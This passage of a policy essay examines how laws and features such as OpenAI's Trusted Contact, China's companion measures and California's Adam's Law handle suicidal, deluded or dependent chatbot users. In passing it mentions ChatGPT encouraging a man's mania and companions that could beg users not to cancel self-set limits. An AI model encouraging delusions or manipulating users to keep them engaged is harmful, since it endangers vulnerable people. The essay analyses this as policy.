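These steps make a false alarm less damaging, because the user has picked the contact and knows that an alert may be coming. But the contact has little information. A sister who calls and hears that everything is fine will not know whether the alert was mistaken or the user is hiding something. OpenAI acknowledges that an alert may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing. Its announcement doesn't include figures for how many people have enrolled or how often an alert leads to help.

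The feature covers only serious concerns about self-harm. Brooks's belief that the fate of the world depended on his formula would not have triggered it, and neither would the teacher's evenings. Extending it to delusions would require reviewers to decide whether a belief was false, often with only the user's account. Extending it to dependence would require them to choose a threshold, and researchers have not agreed on one. An alert about every long conversation would reach the relatives of many people who were fine.

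Users who see no problem also have little reason to enrol. Rottenberg had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, so an alert might have reached her parents if the feature had existed and she had named one of them. But she was hiding those thoughts from everyone close to her, and someone doing that has a reason not to name anyone. The feature probably suits people who have been through one crisis and want help sooner in the next.

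OpenAI built Trusted Contact on an earlier feature that can alert parents whose account is linked to their teenager's if the teenager shows signs of acute distress. Teenagers may not have much choice about their parents' involvement.

### Legal duties to contact somebody

China's measures go furthest in involving another person. Providers must require users to register and give necessary information, such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. If a user clearly shows signs of a life-threatening crisis, such as suicide or self-harm, the provider must intervene and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact. An adult may have chosen the contact, but only because the service required one, so this is closer to contact without consent than Trusted Contact is.

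The provider must also contact that person when a user is suffering or has suffered a major loss of property. This could help someone who is happily giving away her savings on a chatbot's advice. However, the measures do not define a major loss, and a relative who hears about it afterwards may be unable to get the money back. If a user merely seems too dependent, the provider only has to show a prominent reminder that the replies come from an AI.

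An earlier draft of the measures would have required a human to take over the conversation when a user clearly brought up self-harm. The scholar Jeremy Daum warned that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The final measures omit this requirement and let the provider decide what help to offer.

The American laws ask less of companies. The table compares the rules as they stood in early December 2026.

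| Rule | If the user seems suicidal | Long use or dependence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's measures | Intervene and contact the guardian or emergency contact | Reminder every two hours, and another if the user seems dependent | In force since 15 July 2026 |
| New York's companion law | Refer the user to a crisis service | Reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human | In force since November 2025 |
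| California's SB 243 | Refer the user to a crisis service | Break reminder every three hours for known minors | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California's Adam's Law, under-18s only | Notify a linked parent or offer a direct connection to a crisis line | Default limits of one hour a session and two hours a day | Main duties begin 1 July 2027 |

Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* gives the start date of California's SB 243, and LegiScan's *CA SB243* contains the bill's wording on break reminders. Neither SB 243 nor New York's companion law requires a company to tell an adult's family anything. Adam's Law will replace SB 243's special duties towards known minors.

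Under California's enacted text, a company that determines a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line, or do both. If it notifies the parent, it must tell the child. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported instead that companies would have to alert parents to a threat of self-harm.

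New York has passed a second law, which bans a dozen kinds of "unsafe" companion features for under-18s and takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) lists pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm among the banned behaviours. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that penalties could include shutting down the chatbot. A teenager attached to a companion could then lose it because of how the company had treated other children.

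### When the contact is the danger

The crisis rule in Adam's Law does not require a company to notify a parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child. This exception is sensible, but the company may have no way of knowing that it applies, because most of what it knows about the child's home comes from the chat. A girl whose father hits her may never have mentioned him to the chatbot. A boy who has talked about being gay may not have said that his parents would throw him out.

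Choosing the contact in advance does not remove this danger. A controlling husband can insist that his wife name him, then check that she has not changed the setting. She may also have named him years earlier, before he became violent. An alert without a transcript still tells him that she has talked about self-harm, and he could use that against her in a custody case even if she later removes him as a contact.

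Some users may also stop confiding in the chatbot. Suppose that 1,000 suicidal people tell one how they feel, and it persuades 100 of them to get help. If a fifth kept quiet because the chatbot might send an alert, 800 would still talk to it and, at the same rate, 80 would get help. The alerts would then have to bring help to at least 20 of the other 720 to make up for the loss, and to more if some alerts reached people like the controlling husband. These numbers are invented, and the real effect could be smaller, particularly if users had chosen their own contacts. But a company that counted only successful alerts would miss the people who had stopped confiding in the chatbot.

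A direct connection to a crisis line avoids some of these risks because it does not inform anyone the user lives with. The user can also ignore it. For an adult who has not named a contact, it is usually a better first step than calling a relative, unless the danger is so immediate that emergency services are needed.

### Restricting access

Restrictions can be blunt. In early July 2026, two of China's biggest AI services, Doubao (about 345 million monthly users) and Qwen (about 166 million), gave users about ten days' notice that they would shut down the custom characters people had built. China's measures ban virtual partners and relatives for minors but not for adults. According to Just Security, the wording left companies to judge what counted as sustained emotional interaction, and they removed the characters while keeping their general assistants.

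Some users mourned characters they had modelled on dead relatives or partners. Others were angry about losing a companion they had come to see as a lover after two years of daily conversation. Some parents were relieved. The measures let users copy their chat records, but this does not restore the characters. Doubao's owner, ByteDance, directed users to Maoxiang, another of its apps, and smaller companion apps kept running. The shutdown may therefore have greatly harmed attached users while doing little to help those who moved to other apps.

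The best evidence that less access can help is the trial in which people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks ended up slightly less lonely than those who gave them up for a day. But the participants had agreed to take part, and most used ChatGPT for work. The result is therefore a reason to suggest a break to the teacher, but poor support for locking out an adult who relies on a companion and has refused to take a break.

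For children, the default limits in Adam's Law are easier to undo, but only by a parent with a linked account. The daily limit covers only chatbots under one company's control, so a child who reaches it could open a rival's app. A 16-year-old using a chatbot to cope with abuse at home could also run out of time when she most wants to talk, although the law still allows the chatbot to give her information about abuse.

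### Compulsory treatment

Compulsory treatment needs much stronger grounds than an unhealthy attachment. In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that a state cannot confine someone merely for being mentally ill if the person is not dangerous and can live safely in freedom, alone or with help from willing family or friends. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Court required clear and convincing evidence for long-term commitment. Details vary by state, and emergency holds have their own rules.

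In England, the Mental Health Act 1983 allows doctors to detain someone for assessment for up to 28 days. Two doctors must normally agree that the person has a mental disorder serious enough to warrant detention, and that detention is needed for their health or safety or to protect others. A specially trained professional usually makes the application, and the patient can appeal to a tribunal. The Act does not count dependence on alcohol or drugs alone as a mental disorder, so dependence on a chatbot would be a very weak ground for detention.

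By contrast, the delusions, lack of sleep and refusal of medication of the man whose mania ChatGPT encouraged would have given doctors grounds to detain him even if he had never used a chatbot. The transcript only helped explain why he was refusing treatment.

Detention can save a life, but it can also make someone lose a job or avoid doctors afterwards. Compulsion also does not reliably improve later results. OCTET, an English randomised trial published in 2013, compared community treatment orders, which impose conditions on patients after they leave hospital, with a usually much briefer form of supervised leave. In each group, 36% of patients were readmitted within a year. The trial covered people with psychosis and did not test the initial detention, so it is not evidence against emergency care, but it is a reason to doubt that prolonged control would work better for a chatbot user than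 a plan the user accepts.

### Consent given in advance

A person who expects her judgement to fail can ask others to overrule her when it does. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. Some people with bipolar disorder make a similar arrangement. A woman might write, while she is well, that doctors should treat her even if she objects, should she stop sleeping and start giving away money. Dutch law has a formal version, called a self-binding declaration.

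A chatbot user could do the same. She might name her sister, list warning signs such as four nights without sleep, and say what should happen if they appear. For example, the app could alert her sister or close for three days. The safety plan that the 19-year-old patient helped write was somewhat similar, although he made it during treatment. An arrangement made before any trouble began would be more useful to someone who later saw nothing wrong.

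Trusted Contact does not bind the user in this way, because she can remove the contact whenever she likes. If her sister is the contact and she comes to believe that her family is plotting against the chatbot, she can remove her sister. A binding version would ignore the removal, at least for a while. The company would then have to decide whether to follow her original instruction or her later decision to cancel it.

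In psychiatry, doctors can sometimes justify following the earlier instruction because the patient can no longer understand or weigh the decision. The teacher may still be able to do both. Suppose she agreed in January that the app should close at nine, and in June she wants it open until eleven. The chatbot may have influenced her, or she may have found that she likes the later conversations. Her decision in January doesn't automatically override her decision in June, and letting a company enforce the old rule indefinitely would treat an ordinary change of mind as an illness.

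A short delay before users can cancel a limit they have set for themselves is a reasonable compromise. In Britain, people can use GAMSTOP to block themselves from licensed gambling websites for six months, a year or five years, and they cannot cancel before the chosen period ends. For a chatbot, a delay of a few days might be enough to get past a bad night, and the limit could expire after a year unless the user renewed it. Users should also be able to cancel through a settings page rather than in the chat, because a companion that begs people to stay could talk them into cancelling.

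Delaying a change to a limit on hours is safe, but delaying the removal of a contact could be dangerous. A woman who has just realised that her husband is abusive needs to remove him immediately, and the company cannot reliably distinguish her from a woman whose delusion has turned her against a kind husband. The company should therefore remove any contact as soon as the user asks. Her other instructions could stay in place until the delay ended, and a crisis service would replace the husband unless she named someone else.
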